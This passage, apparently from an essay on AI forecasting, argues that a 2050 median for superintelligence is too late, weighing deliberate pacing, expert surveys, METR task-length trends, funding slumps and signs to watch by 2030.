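Such ceilings would make some tasks useless for identifying superintelligence, but they wouldn't stop AI from surpassing people in chip design, mathematics, software or drug discovery, where the best human work is probably far from the limit. A forecaster who thinks these ceilings are everywhere should give some probability to superintelligence never arriving, which is different from expecting it in 2050.

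### Deliberate delay

Governments or companies could also choose to wait, but the delays so far have been short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Delaying superintelligence by twenty years would take about eighty 90-day waits.

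More than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But researchers don't make that decision, and forecasters who have studied the politics expect modest delays.

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), Oscar reports that eight forecasters from the forecasting organisation Swift Centre gave a pooled 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by at least a year. Their individual estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%. Combined with the pooled 19%, that range implies roughly a 3% to 15% chance of a delay of at least two years.

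The forecasters expected that a longer delay would need government intervention, and perhaps an AI-caused catastrophe to prompt it. In the United States, federal pacing would require either the president's support or two-thirds majorities in both chambers of Congress. The US lead over China also limits how long the United States could wait alone. Oscar calculates that the pooled forecast moves the AI Futures Project's median for TED-AI by only seven to nine months. The calculation treats pacing as equally likely on every timeline, although a longer timeline gives governments more time to act.

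A delay of decades would require a lasting international agreement, and enforcing one would get harder every year. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and better software halves that number each year. Training would take about 100 chips after ten years and a single chip after seventeen. At that rate, an agreement that covered only large data centres would fail long before 2050. A lasting agreement would also have to restrict research into more efficient software, which is much easier to hide than a large data centre. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows that restrictions can last for decades. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since then, and enriching uranium has not become easier nearly as fast as training does in this example.

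The chance of such an agreement would have to be high to produce a late median. Suppose a forecaster's median without an agreement is the end of 2034, with a constant yearly chance of superintelligence arriving. If an effective agreement would rule out superintelligence until after 2050, a 10% chance of one would delay the median by less than a year and a half, and delaying it to the end of 2050 would take a 43% chance. Nothing in the politics of 2026 supports a chance that high, though a catastrophe could change the politics quickly.

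### What the panel's answers reveal

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary of the survey gives the panel's dates but not its answers to that question, so the clearest explanations come from an earlier survey about AI research and technology companies. The institute reports that some panellists in that survey wrote about an investment bubble and others about steadily improving AI agents.

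A burst bubble could slow AI, and earlier slumps suggest by how much. Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each slump lasted roughly six years. A similar slump starting soon might move a median forecast from 2035 to 2041. Moving it to 2050 would take two or three slumps, and companies would keep the chips and software they already had.

The panel's nearer forecasts suggest that its members expect progress to slow sharply. The median expert thought AI would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. When the survey opened, the best AI could manage that success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. The experts' date therefore implies that task length will double about every 21 months, compared with every seven months or less on METR's trend.

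AI may have reached that milestone already. If METR's curve has a slope of 1, a 50% task time horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about ten hours. The true slope could be shallower, which would make the 80% horizon shorter. Still, the experts' median forecast for the milestone looks several years too late, and the same experts forecast AGI in 2050.

The experts' answers about AI's impact also fit poorly with the 2050 date. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, but their median answers imply about a 22% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. Averages and medians can differ. Some experts may also expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of AGI, while others may expect AGI before their colleagues accept it. In either case, the 2050 date makes the panel look more sceptical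 about AI than it is.

### Testing a 2050 median

If the chance of superintelligence is the same each year, a median at the end of 2050 implies about an 8% chance by the end of 2029 and 11% by the end of 2030. Those figures are low but not absurd. A forecaster would also get about 11% by giving a 50% chance to each of the four conditions for superintelligence by 2030 (automated research, compounding gains, transfer to other fields and no interruption) and allowing a 5% chance by another route.

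An 8% chance is too low for AGI. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies and matches professionals on a fast-growing share of freelance projects. It still has serious weaknesses in judgement and reliability, but no one's forecasting record justifies more than 90% confidence that these will last three years.

The 2050 forecast for superintelligence is harder to defend for the 2030s. If the chance is the same every year, the forecast implies only a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives in that decade, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. By then companies will probably have many times today's computing power, and AI will probably do much more of the research. The forecaster has to explain why neither makes success much more likely.

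One explanation is that current methods won't lead to superintelligence, even with modest additions. The next table shows how confident of this a forecaster has to be to forecast several decades. In this illustration, superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within five years if modest additions are enough, and within forty years if they aren't.

| Chance that current methods suffice | By the end of 2029 | Median | 90% chance by |
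|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2060 | 2153 |
| 25% | 12% | 2051 | 2143 |
| 50% | 20% | About the end of 2038 | 2119 |
| 75% | 27% | 2034 | 2079 |

A forecaster whose median is about 2050 must therefore be three-to-one confident that current methods won't suffice, and must also expect a very slow search for better ones. If they expected that search to take twenty years instead of forty, their median would be late 2040. Three-to-one confidence is defensible for someone persuaded by LeCun, but a forty-year search is harder to defend, given the money and talent now available and AI's growing ability to help.

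### A late median and a long tail

The table also shows that a long tail doesn't justify a late median. A forecaster who is 75% confident in current methods has a median of 2034, but still gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving after 2079. In January, even Kokotajlo and Lifland had ranges for superintelligence that extended well into the next century.

The arguments for late dates are a reason to think we may be missing something, and a forecaster who puts less than 10% on dates after 2050 is probably too confident. But a median of 2050 is justified only if the obstacles are more likely than not to last for decades.

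By that standard, a 2050 median for superintelligence is too late, because it requires an obstacle to last about twice as long as the evidence supports. A forecaster could justify the date by giving a specific reason why a missing idea will take until mid-century, but neither LeCun nor Marcus has given one. 2050 is a more reasonable date for most workplaces to have reorganised around AI, or for machines to do every physical job. A forecast with a median of 2116 for full automation of labour is still harder to defend, because it gives only about a 17% chance by the end of 2050.

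### What should happen by 2030

Three years without superintelligence would be weak evidence for the long forecasts, and signs that appear before superintelligence are more informative. Under the table's assumptions, a reader who starts by giving current methods a 50% chance of being enough would lower that only to 41% by the end of 2029.

If superintelligence is decades away, the growth in task length should slow markedly or stop mattering for real research. On METR's trend, sometime between May and October 2027 AI would reach tasks that take a person three work weeks. Even if task length doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 1,600 hours by the end of 2029. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away should expect AI to miss Sarma and colleagues' milestone of completing real software projects of several weeks on its own, whatever it scores on METR's tests.

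If these forecasts are right, people should also still be choosing the experiments at AI companies in 2030, and the speedup AI gives to progress should have levelled off below a factor of two. World models and other alternatives should have produced interesting research but no system that learns new kinds of work as quickly as a person. Household robots and driverless cars would be a poorer test, because they could remain clumsy even if AI surpassed people at desk work.

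Learning on the job is the most important ability to watch. An AI that became as good as an experienced employee within six months, without anyone retraining it, would remove one of the best reasons to expect a delay of decades. If companies have spent several years trying to build AI that learns this way and still rely on written notes instead in 2030, forecasters with medians in the early 2030s should move them later.
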